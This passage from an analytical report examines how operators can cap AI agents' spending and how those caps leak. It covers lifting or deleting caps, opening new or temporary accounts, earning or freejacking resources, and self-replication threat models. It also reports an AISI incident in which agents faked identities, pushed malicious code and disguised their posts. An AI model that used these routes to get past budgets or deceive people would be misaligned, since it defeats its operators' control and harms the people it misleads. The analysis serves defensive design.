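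A rate limit in money avoids these complications. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), the Gemini API documentation first described one on 23 June. Google allows $10, $50 or $200 of spending every ten minutes, depending on the customer's *usage tier*, a level that rises with payment history. With a ten-minute delay, the overshoot would be about one allowance. Over the 48 hours of the theft in February, the limits would have allowed $2,880, $14,400 and $57,600, so even the highest would have reduced the bill.

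OpenAI also limits how quickly a customer's use can grow. Once an organisation reads a million tokens a minute, OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises it to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which is about fivefold in an hour. If traffic grows faster, OpenAI may refuse requests that are within the ordinary limits. A tree of agents in which each agent starts four more could grow fivefold in one generation, so this limit would slow it down early.

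### Loops that are too slow to notice

Any rate limit high enough for useful work will also allow a slow loop to continue. An agent that makes one 50-cent call a minute spends $5 every ten minutes, half of Google's lowest allowance, and $21,600 over 30 days. The two agents in Ye and Tan's story, which asked each other for clarification for eleven days, would have spent about $30 every ten minutes, well within Google's middle allowance of $50.

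A rate limit that blocks nearly all requests may still allow a large bill. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a customer reported that somebody had used their key to make over a billion requests in about a month. Google refused 99% of them with its rate-limit error but still billed the customer $6,909 for the rest.

A spending cap works well against slow loops. If the agent making 50-cent calls has a $500 cap, it reaches the cap in under 17 hours and overshoots by about $5 in ten minutes. An operator needs both a cap to limit the total and a rate limit to keep the overshoot small.

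Most of these caps reset each month, however. A loop that reaches a monthly cap of $500 on the 31st and keeps retrying can spend another $500 on the 1st. If nobody fixes it, the loop can spend $6,000 a year.

### Keys, projects and organisations

An agent might give each of its subagents a new API key. This wouldn't raise the rate limit with the three main model providers, because none of them counts usage separately for each key.

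OpenAI applies its limits to the organisation and to each project in it. Anthropic sets limits for the organisation, which can set lower ones for its *workspaces* (sections with their own API keys). The organisation's limit still applies even if the workspace limits add up to more, as with Linux control groups. Google applies the Gemini API's ordinary rate limits to each project, so ten projects can make ten times as many requests as one. It also caps monthly spending across each billing account, which can pay for several projects.

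OpenAI counts refused requests toward the per-minute limit, so one agent that keeps resending a request can use up the allowance it shares with every other agent in the project or organisation. A separate limit on each project or workspace prevents that agent from blocking agents in other projects or workspaces.

### What Google Cloud's spending caps cover

In July 2026 Google extended spending caps from the Gemini API to Google Cloud, as a public preview. Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. Customers can't set a single cap for a folder, an organisation or several services together. If a folder has 20 projects and each uses the four eligible services, its owner needs 80 caps, which at $500 each allow $40,000 of spending a month. Customers can create caps through an API, which makes setting up 80 less work, but a new project has no cap until somebody adds one.

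The four services are the Gemini API, Google's platform for building agents, and two services that run a customer's code on demand. The service that rents ordinary virtual machines is not among them. The company with the database task could therefore cap its agents' spending on Gemini but not on virtual machines.

When estimated spending exceeds the cap, Google blocks new use of the service and lets requests in progress finish. Existing storage and running machines stay on, and Google keeps charging for them. Keeping them on protects the customer's data, which matters if the cap was too low, but it leaves the open-ended part of W in place.

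Google unblocks the service at the start of the next month, or earlier if somebody lifts the cap by hand. A cap lifted by hand doesn't take effect again until the next month unless somebody raises its amount. If an agent hits a $500 cap on 3 November and an employee lifts it to finish an urgent job, the service has no cap for the rest of November unless the employee also raises the amount, say to $700.

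A user can lift a cap with a few permissions on the project and none on the billing account. An agent with broad control of its project might have those permissions, and could then remove the block that stopped it. When a cap takes effect, Google also emails every project owner instructions for lifting it, so an agent with access to an owner's mailbox could find them.

Moving a project to another billing account has the same effect. Google Cloud deletes the project's caps on the old account and restores any service they were blocking, and somebody has to set the caps again on the new account. An employee could cause this by accident while reorganising the company's bills, and an agent with permission to change the project's billing account could do it on purpose to get round a cap.

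### Limits from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS

OpenAI's hard limits can cap monthly spending for a project or the whole organisation, and a request has to fit within both limits. Spending by every agent that uses the organisation's keys therefore counts toward the same total, whichever project the agent works in. OpenAI warns that enforcement isn't instant and that spending can slightly exceed the limit, but doesn't say how long the delay is.

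OpenAI's hierarchical spend limit applies to what an organisation buys from OpenAI's API, but not to machines that agents rent elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, a program with one of the organisation's administrator keys can delete the limit with a single request, so an agent should never have such a key.

Anthropic caps monthly API spending for each organisation at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on its tier. The largest customers have no standard cap and negotiate their own arrangements. Other customers can set a lower limit for the organisation and for each workspace except the default one. An operator who wants to limit spending by one group of agents has to put them in their own workspace.

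Anthropic's product for large companies has separate permissions for reading and changing spending limits, so a program can check how much it may spend without being able to raise the limit.

AWS has taken a different approach for agents that buy things. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes a service, previewed in May 2026, that lets agents pay for outside APIs, web content and other agents. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced the full release in August, with payment limits that AWS enforces outside the agent's own program. An operator sets the most that an agent can spend in one payment session, according to AWS's *SessionLimits*.

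Of these controls, this one comes closest to a cap on a single run. It can also avoid the billing delay, since the service can check the limit before it sends a payment. But the limit covers only the agent's payments to others, and the operator still receives an AWS bill for the models and machines the agent uses. Each new session also comes with a new limit, so an agent that could open 1,000 sessions with $10 each could spend $10,000.

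AWS Budgets, an older tool, covers ordinary AWS charges. It can send alerts, and when costs cross a threshold it can also take an action, such as applying a policy that forbids new launches or stopping particular instances. The customer chooses those instances in advance, so the action doesn't stop any that an agent launches later. AWS also updates the cost figures only about every 8 to 12 hours. In the DN42 case, the agent spent an average of $272 an hour, so a 12-hour delay would have allowed an overshoot of about $3,266, half the original bill.

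| Control | Caps one run? | Caps a month? | Caps the whole organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spending cap | No | Yes, for one service in one project | No |
| OpenAI hard limit | No | Yes | Yes, for charges from OpenAI's API |
| Anthropic spending limit | No | Yes | Yes, for charges from Anthropic's API |
| AWS payment session limit | Yes, for payments to others | No | No |
| AWS Budgets action | No | Yes, after a delay of hours | It can apply a policy to all accounts except the management account |

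An operator can improvise a cap on one run with OpenAI by creating a project for that run and giving the project a hard limit. The cap works only if all the subagents use the project's keys and the run finishes before the limit resets at the end of the month.

None of these controls adds up charges from several companies. If an organisation caps spending at $5,000 a month with each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an agent with keys to all three can spend $15,000 a month, even though each provider's cap works.

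Churchill argues that software should check a budget before each paid action, so that it doesn't have to wait for the provider's bill. But the check is reliable only if the software can estimate the action's cost well.

### Prepaid balances and automatic top-ups

A prepaid balance can set a firmer limit than a monthly cap because it doesn't refill automatically each month. Google offers one for the Gemini API and deducts the cost of each request almost immediately. When the balance runs out, services that depend on it stop until the customer buys more, according to Google Cloud's *Split charging cycles for online billing accounts*. An agent with $50 of credit can spend $50 and perhaps a little more, depending on how long the deduction takes.

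Automatic top-ups remove this limit. If a customer switches them on, the provider charges the customer's card whenever the balance runs low. The most that agents can spend is then

initial balance + number of top-ups × amount of each top-up,

and the number of top-ups may have no maximum. With top-ups of $50, the accounting agent would have needed one every 3.6 seconds, or about 1,000 in an hour. The bank that issued the card might well have blocked the payments, but the prepaid balance itself would have limited nothing.

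People have good reason to switch on automatic top-ups, which keep a service running when its balance gets low. In the OpenAI forum thread *Auto-recharge silently failed*, RyanW described a balance that stayed below $100 for half an hour without a top-up, and worried that the service would stop during the night. Without top-ups, somebody has to watch the balance of every system that must keep running.

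Gloo, a company that sells API access, limits automatic top-ups to a set amount each week. If the limit is $200, an agent can spend at most $200 a week on top of the initial balance, unless somebody adds money by hand. This keeps the service running through ordinary variations in use while limiting how much a runaway agent can spend.

Payments can also raise the provider's own monthly limit. OpenAI moves organisations to higher tiers as they pay more:

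| Total paid so far | Monthly usage limit |
|---|---|
| $5 | $100 |
| $50 | $500 |
| $100 | $1,000 |
| $250 | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | $200,000 |

Each monthly limit is higher than the total payment needed to reach the next tier. In principle, a runaway agent with automatic top-ups could start under a $100 limit and reach the $200,000 limit after paying $1,000, without anyone asking for an increase. A hard limit set by the customer doesn't rise automatically, so an organisation that uses automatic top-ups should set one.

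## What happens to the limits when an agent can open new accounts?

A hard limit covers one organisation's spending with one provider. An agent that reaches the limit may be able to continue by opening another account, which starts with its own quota and no recorded spending. How far the original limits still apply then depends mostly on the payer, the person or organisation billed for an account. The new account may belong to the same organisation, be with another provider but charged to the same payer, or have no link to the payer.

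### A new account in the same organisation

Suppose the company with the database task gives its root agent administrator rights over its AWS organisation, which has one account with a quota of 5 vCPUs and works in a single region. The agent creates nine more accounts, reaching the default quota of ten accounts, and its descendants can now run 50 vCPUs. At an assumed 4 cents per vCPU-hour, the most they can spend on these machines over 30 days rises from $144 to $1,440.

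The company still gets the bill for all ten accounts. A spending limit on the first account doesn't cover spending on the other nine, but a limit on the whole organisation, like the one OpenAI offers for its API, would.

Low quotas make the delay in AWS's cost figures tolerable, since 50 vCPUs cost only $24 in 12 hours. But if the agent moved an account out of the organisation, the company's later bills would not include it.

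### A new account with another provider

A person normally has to open an account with a new provider by filling in a form, entering a card number and copying an access key. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all still required a person to open the account. An agent with the right login can add accounts to an existing AWS organisation, but that organisation already has a payer.

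Some other providers have removed most of these steps. On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs on its own network, announced a protocol that it had designed with the payments company Stripe. An agent can use it to open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, buy a web address and receive an access key. Stripe calls its product for this Stripe Projects. Once the user has signed in to Stripe, the process has three parts, according to Cloudflare (2026):

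1. *Discovery.* The agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services from many providers, and chooses the ones that suit the user's request.
2. *Identity.* Stripe vouches for the user. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns credentials that the agent can use. If an account exists, Cloudflare asks the user to grant access to it.
3. *Payment.* Stripe sends Cloudflare a *payment token*, which lets Cloudflare charge the user without the agent ever seeing the card number. By default, Stripe lets the agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

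Cloudflare says the user must accept its terms of service, but no other step has to involve a person once a payment method is in place. Even that step can be automated, because Stripe's command-line tool has an option, meant for scripts and agents, that accepts a provider's terms without asking. Stripe also instructs agents not to send users to sign up by hand with the providers in its catalogue.

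The new accounts belong to the user, and Stripe charges the providers' costs to a payment method on the user's Stripe account. Cloudflare creates an account only if the user's email address doesn't already have one, so an agent can't use the protocol to open a second Cloudflare account for the same person.

With a single provider, the limit covers the whole tree of agents. The tool writes the credentials to a file in the project's folder, where subagents can use them too, and all their charges count toward the same $100. But the agent can open an account with every provider in the catalogue. With P providers and a limit of L for each,

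total spending per month ≤ P × L.

In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna put the catalogue at 49 providers in 2026. Stripe's documentation later listed 66. The default limit of $100 a month per provider therefore allows $6,600 a month in total, which is $1,700 more than before, without any user changing a setting.

Stripe offers a "global" limit, but it is only the default for each provider and not a total that they share. In Stripe's own example, three providers under a global limit of $100 can charge $300 between them. Users who want a total have to divide it among the providers themselves. Suppose a company sets the global limit to $1 and allows $60 for each of the three providers it needs. The most its agents can spend in a month is then

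3 × $60 + 63 × $1 = $243,

and this grows by $1 whenever another provider joins.

The agent could use these accounts to run more agents. Four of the 66 providers (Blaxel, Daytona, E2B and Runloop) offer *sandboxes*, which are isolated machines for running code, and OpenRouter sells access to models. Under the default limit, an agent could spend $500 a month with these five. The spending wouldn't appear on the company's AWS bill, and the usage wouldn't count toward its AWS quotas.

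### How firm the $100 limit is

Providers describe the effect of the limit differently. Prisma, which sells databases, rejects an upgrade to a plan that costs more than the limit, so a user with a $100 limit couldn't move to its $129 plan. Charges for extra use count toward the same limit.

Kernel, which runs web browsers for agents, warns that charges above the limit will fail. A failed charge protects the card, but the customer may still owe the money if Kernel or another provider has already delivered the service. Kernel also says the default is often $50, half of Cloudflare's figure, so users should check their own limit. Existing Kernel customers may continue to pay Kernel directly, and those charges presumably don't count toward Stripe's limit.

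Anyone who can run the tool may also be able to raise the limit. Stripe's *projects billing* describes a single command for raising it and mentions no separate approval by a person. Stripe recommends the same command on its help page to users whose limit is blocking a new service. An agent trying to finish its task could follow that advice.

Cloudflare suggests budget alerts rather than a cap for users who want to spend more than $100. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted Willison complaining that Cloudflare still had no hard billing cap for Workers, its service for running small programs. A user who raises Stripe's limit to $5,000 therefore has no lower cap at Cloudflare.

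Stripe's limit also applies only to payments made through Stripe. Cloudflare lets any platform with signed-in users open accounts for them in the same way. If a user gave agents access to three such platforms, each platform could have its own limit, or none.

The user's card may provide the overall cap that Stripe doesn't. If every provider charges the same card, and the bank declines any payment that would take the month's total above $300, the providers can't collect more than that. But agents may already have used the services by the time the bank declines the payments, so the user could still owe money to several providers.

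### A new account with no link to the payer

If an agent opens an account under an invented name, none of the company's limits cover what it uses there. The company receives no bill for the account and may never learn that it exists. Cancelling the root agent's login doesn't close the account, so agents running there could continue.

| Limit or record | New account in the same organisation | New account elsewhere, same payer | New account with no link to the payer |
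|---|---|---|---|
| Quota on machines | Starts again | Starts again | Starts again |
| Spending cap on the whole organisation | Includes the new account | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Stripe's limit | Doesn't apply | Applies to each provider separately | Doesn't apply |
| The payer's bill | Includes the new account | Includes the new account | Leaves it out |

An agent can open an account without a payer and without deceiving anyone. In June 2026, Cloudflare introduced *temporary accounts*, which an agent can create with one command and without signing up (Cloudflare, 2026). In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain that a sign-up process designed for people stops an unattended agent, which may then choose another provider.

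A temporary account has no bill that could reach the company, so Cloudflare limits these accounts in other ways. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists the main ones:

- Before Cloudflare creates an account, the agent's computer has to complete a long calculation. The documentation's example takes 16 million steps, which have to run one after another.
- Cloudflare limits how often it creates these accounts and may reject requests that fail its checks for abuse.
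- It deletes each account after 60 minutes unless a person claims it.
- An account can have one database of up to 100 MB and can store up to 1,000 files of 5 MB each.

At an assumed two million steps a second, the calculation takes eight seconds, which costs less than a hundredth of a cent on one vCPU. It slows down a program opening thousands of accounts, but it wouldn't stop one with many machines.

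Deleting the accounts is more effective because it limits how much an agent can have at once. Assuming Cloudflare lets an agent create ten accounts an hour, the agent never has more than ten at a time, and their databases hold at most 1 GB together. The total over time is still unlimited, because the agent can create new accounts as old ones expire.

### When new accounts pay for themselves

Ordinary accounts cost more to open, since the applicant may need a phone number or a card. Let a be the cost of opening one. The account may also bring free credit, or let the agent run up charges that nobody pays, worth f to the agent. If f can take the place of money, each account really costs the agent a − f. With a budget of M, the number of accounts is then at most

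M / (a − f), for a greater than f.

Suppose an agent has $100 and pays $2 to open each account.

| Free credit or unpaid use per account | Net cost per account | Most accounts that $100 allows |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | 50 |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 200 |
| $1.90 | $0.10 | 1,000 |
| $2.00 or more | None | No limit from money |

If each account costs $2 to open and brings $3, the agent gains a dollar every time. An agent that spent all its money on new accounts in each round would have 50% more after every round, so $100 would become nearly $5,800 after ten. Its budget would no longer limit the number of accounts, which would grow until a provider noticed or the sign-up checks slowed the agent down.

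However, free credit often can't buy the next account. An agent can't use an hour of free computing to pay for a phone number unless it can sell the hour or would otherwise have spent cash on it. If every account requires cash, $100 still buys only 50 accounts, but if each comes with $15 of free computing, the agent gets $750 of computing for its $100. The budget then limits the number of accounts but not what the agents consume. An agent could also get around a budget by earning money, which would add to M.

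### Free accounts for mining cryptocurrency

Some cryptocurrency miners open free accounts on a large scale and leave the providers to pay for the computing, a practice known as *freejacking*. *Mining* means performing calculations for a chance to receive new coins, so it turns computing into money.

*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes one such operation, which the security company Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, where programmers store and test code; 2,000 at Heroku, which runs web applications; and 900 at Buddy, which tests and releases software.

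Morin estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and that accounts with the other companies cost $7 to $10. If all the accounts were in full use, the providers would have lost roughly $21,000 to $29,000 a month.

The miners earned very little from this. According to Morin, earning $137 would have taken several thousand accounts and about $103,000 of GitHub's computing. At that rate, the miners earned about 2 cents from an account that cost GitHub $15. If they needed new accounts each month, a sign-up check that cost them 5 cents per account would have made the operation unprofitable.

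Unlike a miner, an agent that needs the computing for its own work could save up to $15 with the same account. A $1 sign-up cost would make mining unprofitable but still leave the agent up to $14 ahead. Morin's estimates use the price a customer would have paid, so GitHub's real costs may have been lower, but that doesn't change what the account is worth to someone who would otherwise have bought the computing.

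Three months later, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a report by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the number of accounts at more than 130,000, over 40 times as many as Sysdig had found. Of these, 100,723 were on Heroku. At the peak in November 2022, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute, or 4,320 to 7,200 a day if it never paused. Unit 42 could see only part of the operation, so its count may be too low.

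The group also used paid services and abandoned the accounts when the bills came. Unit 42 was highly confident that the group had opened some of these accounts with false profiles and card details. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspected that others were much larger. Unpaid bills add to f, and the most they can add depends on how much a provider lets a new customer use before paying.

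### What providers put in the way

Providers can make accounts harder to open by asking for a card, a phone number or an identity document, or by setting a *CAPTCHA*, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Morin describes CAPTCHAs and card checks as common responses to the abuse of free accounts, but the PURPLEURCHIN group got past several of these defences.

A card or phone number also lets a provider link accounts. If a hundred accounts use the same card, the provider can apply one limit to all of them, so that opening another adds no allowance. This link may matter more than the price of the card or phone number. Stolen card details break it, because the accounts appear to belong to different people, who also get the bills.

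Other defences reduce what a new account is worth. A low starting quota does this, but it is weaker when each region has a separate quota. A new AWS account can use 17 regions, and running 5 vCPUs in each would cost $2,448 a month at 4 cents per vCPU-hour. If the customer never paid, AWS could lose that much on ordinary machines in the first month. Requiring payment in advance would avoid nearly all of this loss, but it also puts off honest customers who want to try a service first.

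Heroku (2022) announced on 25 August that it would end its free plans altogether, and that they would start to close on 28 November. The reason it gave was the "extraordinary amount of effort" its staff spent on managing fraud and abuse. The announcement came before either report on PURPLEURCHIN, so the reports can't have prompted it. Closing the free plans removed the reason for mass sign-ups, but honest users lost the plans too.

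### Would an agent open accounts by itself?

People wrote the programs that opened accounts for PURPLEURCHIN, so the operation doesn't show whether an AI agent would do the same on its own initiative. Much of the public testing of related skills comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other machines. The best models at the time could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks.

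Those models are now old, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has since included simplified self-replication tasks. Success on a simplified task can show that a model is capable of a step, but not how often an agent would get past a real provider's checks or whether it would try without being asked.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from an accident during a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, which AISI describes in its *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

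In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The accounts were meant to persuade people, not to obtain computing or free credit. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so 10 runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents open accounts. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its limits, and AISI couldn't tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. The incident does show that a current model can decide to create false identities to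 finish its task, at least with its usual filters off.

The agent also left accounts behind, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. If one agent pays $2 to open an account and nine others use it, the cost per agent falls to 20 cents. The other nine may not be descendants of the first, in which case a record of which agent started which wouldn't connect them to the account.

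### Keeping new accounts within the limits

An operator can try to prevent agents from opening accounts by denying their logins permission to create them and by keeping the agents away from sign-up pages, payment cards, phone numbers and mailboxes. AISI responded to its incident partly by tightening control over internet access in such exercises. Restricting access is harder when an agent's work requires it to browse widely, because nobody can list every page where it might sign up for something.

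Temporary accounts make it even harder to refuse agents, because they require neither a card nor a mailbox. Cloudflare doesn't create one for a user who is already logged in, but an agent that controls the command line could log out first. Providers also have a commercial reason to let agents in. Chatterjee and colleagues expect unattended agents to go elsewhere when they meet a sign-up form. If they do, a provider that keeps the form will lose customers to one that drops it.

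If every new account counted against its creator's limit, agents could open accounts without escaping the root's limit. Linux already does this for user namespaces. Stripe is well placed to do something similar, because it vouches for the user and passes on the means of payment for each account. According to Banna, it already shows users their total spending across all providers. If Stripe also refused payments once that total reached $300, an agent could still choose among all 66 providers but could not charge $6,600. Providers that charge only at the end of the month would still report some of the spending too late.

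A common standard could extend this link to services that don't use Stripe. In May 2026 the identity company WorkOS launched one called *auth.md*, in collaboration with Cloudflare. A company that already knows the user can vouch for them when an agent registers with a new service. If the user later withdraws permission, WorkOS expects that company to notify the service. This could help an operator shut down many accounts from one place, but it wouldn't limit what those accounts spend before then.

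The standard also lets services accept anonymous agents, which WorkOS lists as a supported type of identity. An anonymous account has no creator to charge. No single company opens every account on the internet, so none can ensure that the creator is always recorded, as the Linux kernel does.

Providers could also share information about new customers. PURPLEURCHIN used several companies at once, and each company could see only its own accounts. If they compared card and phone numbers, they might notice that a hundred accounts had the same owner. Morin and Unit 42 both published identifying details, such as usernames and network addresses, but these lists mainly help to find existing accounts and can't include names the group hasn't made up yet.

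Sharing customer data exposes honest customers' details to more companies, and a family or an office that shares one card could look like a single suspicious customer. Even a correct match shows only that two accounts have the same owner. To limit what the owner's agents spend in total, the providers would also have to share what they charge the owner, quickly enough to refuse a request that would exceed the limit.

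## Can an agent obtain resources outside its budget, or do harm with very few?

An agent can exceed its budget without opening an account. If it earns money and can spend what it earns, then

total spending ≤ initial budget + income.

Suppose the company with the database task gives its root agent $100, and the agent earns another $40 by selling programming work. The tree can now spend $140, even if every parent obeys the conservation rule when it divides money among its children. Agents can also get resources beyond the budget by using computing that nobody charges to the company. Budgets measure only the resources agents use, and an agent can do a lot of damage with very few.

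### Agents meant to pay their own way

Several projects have tried to build programs that pay for their own operation. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that pay their rent in Bitcoin and can fund child servers. A server may start a child only if it would have enough money left afterwards to keep itself running for a set time. The parent pays the child's first rent and gives the child 40% of the remaining Bitcoin.

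Suppose a server has $300 and costs $1 a day to run, the set time is 100 days, and a child's first rent and fees come to $20. The parent pays the $20, gives the child $112 and keeps $168. Neither server can then afford another child until more money comes in. As under the conservation rule, a parent can't give away more than it has, but nobody limits the servers' total earnings.

TBPN Digest (2026) describes Conway, an open-source project that gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent can use it to rent machines, buy web addresses and pay for its own model calls without a person approving each step. The project's creator, Sigil Wen, says of the agent, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, successful agents can start child agents and fund their wallets, and the software records which agent started which. An operator could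 use that record to charge a child's spending to its ancestors, but separate wallets don't do this by themselves.

In another experiment, Spore.fun, an agent may produce two children once its cryptocurrency token reaches a valuation of 500,000, presumably in dollars, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). This valuation is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens that could ever exist, so an agent can reach it even if people have spent far less than that on its token.

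Few figures exist for what agents have actually earned, and most are small. The blog samiopenlife, written in the voice of an AI agent, self-reports that the agent spent $2,370 in 79 days and earned $50. All five ways the agent tried to earn money failed within the first 40 days. One site suspended its account, another limited how often it could post, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids.

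Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, cite a more successful agent whose builder says it published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, which a 2025 BBC headline called a crypto millionaire. Its money may have come from rising token prices, which are a less dependable source of income than regular work.

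### How many agents an income can support

Let I be a group's net income per day, after fees and the other costs of earning it, and let c be the cost of running one agent for a day. If N agents are running, the group's money changes each day by I − N × c. The group can continue indefinitely only if N × c is no greater than I, so the largest sustainable population is

N = I / c, rounded down.

Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for agents that use MiniMax M2.5, an inexpensive model released in 2026. The blog-writing agent's $200 a week, or $28.57 a day, would cover one such agent, but not quite one like samiopenlife's, which costs $30 a day. Samiopenlife's agent earned 63 cents a day, enough to run it for about half an hour.

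A thousand agents at $24 a day each would need a net income of $8.76 million a year. Savings can support a larger group than income alone, for a while. A million dollars would run a thousand agents for about six weeks, even if they earned nothing.

The formula gives a fixed limit only if the group's total income doesn't grow with the number of agents. If every agent earned $25 a day and cost $24, each new agent would pay for itself and the population could keep growing. In practice, the agents would eventually compete for the same customers. If all the work they could find were worth $2,400 a day, the population would stop growing at 100 agents.

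*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces concern about a loop of earning and copying to a threat model that Google DeepMind and other researchers proposed in May 2023. In that model, an AI system earns money, acquires resources and copies itself, and the larger group of systems then earns more.

Whether a developer can stop such a group depends partly on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues point out that if all the agents share one wallet, the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the funds. If each agent has its own wallet, there is no shared balance to withdraw. In a third arrangement, each agent keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one, but withdrawing the shared money doesn't affect the private wallets.

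Even agents that share a single wallet can spend more than its starting balance if their income goes into it. To keep the original limit, an operator can have customers pay into an account that the agents can't spend from.

### Free services and other people's machines

Lower costs, like higher income, allow more agents. Free services, including the credit that comes with some new accounts, can cover part of an agent's running cost. If they cover $20 of the $24 a day that each agent costs, the blog-writing agent's income supports seven agents instead of one.

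When an agent takes over someone else's machine or uses a stolen key, like the one behind the $82,314 Gemini bill, the owner pays. Running then costs the agent almost nothing, so the number of agents is limited by how quickly owners and providers find them and shut them down, rather than by money. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race in which the group persists if it starts new agents faster than others remove them.

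Suppose each agent starts an average of one copy every ten days, which adds 10% to the population each day. If providers shut down 8% of the agents each day, the population grows by 2% a day and doubles in about five weeks. If they shut down 12%, it shrinks by 2% a day.

During tests in 2026, agents at several organisations used outside systems without permission. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns particularly about agents that disregard resource quotas or instructions not to multiply. A cloud quota can stop such an agent from launching more machines in the organisation's account, but not from running on machines elsewhere.

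For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places uncontrolled replication near the limit of what an organisation deploying agents can govern. It lists possible measures, including caps on resources, the number of agents and cumulative spending, and not deploying agents capable enough to replicate. The caps have to work before agents leave the organisation's systems, since it can't enforce them on someone else's machine.

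### What has changed since METR's analysis

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, analysed how agents might copy themselves without permission. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, divides this replication into earning money, obtaining computers, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to changing conditions or security measures. A population of agents that funds itself needs to do all four. An agent that can copy itself but earns nothing will run out of money unless it finds free or stolen computing.

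Later evidence is stronger for agents copying themselves than for agents earning money. The 2025 self-replication study reported that agents copied themselves without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says that frontier agents have attempted replication in controlled evaluations, although an agent acting on its own faces more barriers than one that people deploy to replicate.

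To assess whether agents can earn money, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects. A leading agent succeeded at 2.5% of them, or one in 40. If each attempt costs $10, each success has to bring in $400 to break even. Newer models probably do better than this 2025 result. But a higher success rate alone wouldn't show that an agent makes a profit, and Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures both revenue and costs.

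They accept that steady self-funding is too difficult for now, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable at only one kind of work, and perhaps only some of the time. They also warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may find that illegal work pays better. A population estimate based only on honest freelance work could therefore be too low.

### Harm that costs almost nothing

A request to delete a database may cost less than a cent in tokens and need no new machine, so a $100 budget for model calls would allow thousands of them. It would also allow thousands of requests to send $10,000 from the company's bank account, unless the budget counts the payments too.

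The simplest protection is to withhold permissions that an agent could misuse, but some tasks require them. An agent that removes expired customer records must be able to delete records, and one that pays suppliers must be able to send money. Some researchers have therefore proposed budgets that count an agent's effects as well as its costs.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes six ceilings for each session:

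- the number of times that agents may delegate in a chain;
- the total *blast radius*, a score for how much the agents' actions could affect;
- irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data involved;
- combinations of actions across different domains;
- the cost of computing.

Software outside the model sets these ceilings when the session starts and checks them before each action. The agent can't negotiate them, and a subagent's ceilings can't be higher than its parent's.

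The organisation has to give each resource a blast-radius score before the agents start. In Muruaga's default formula,

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

*Scope* measures how many people or systems an action could affect, and *irreversibility* measures how hard the action would be to undo within the time available for recovery. Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The session's ceiling comes from the organisation's analysis of how much harm a type of task could do to the business. By default, each subagent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's.

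The table uses Muruaga's example scores. The last column assumes that the root's ceiling is 1 and that the agents have used none of it.

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score | Agents that may affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | Root and first five generations |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | Root and first two generations |
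| Customer's personal data | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | Root only |
| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | Root only |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | Root only |

These scores are judgements, and their totals are even less precise. Seven calendar entries have a combined score of 0.98, which is higher than the production database's score, although most companies would much rather lose the entries. With a ceiling of 1, the root could change only seven entries, even if its task was to reschedule a meeting for 20 people.

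Muruaga proves that an agent can never affect more than its parent could, if the software follows the rules. The proof covers only one chain of delegation. Agents with the same parent could still do more together than the parent could alone, unless the software also counts their actions toward a shared total.

Muruaga's system also forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. On InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Removing one forbidden pair from the rules let 39.9% of those attempts succeed. Even with the full set of rules, 60.4% of the 510 attacks designed to cause direct harm succeeded. Each successful attack needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take.

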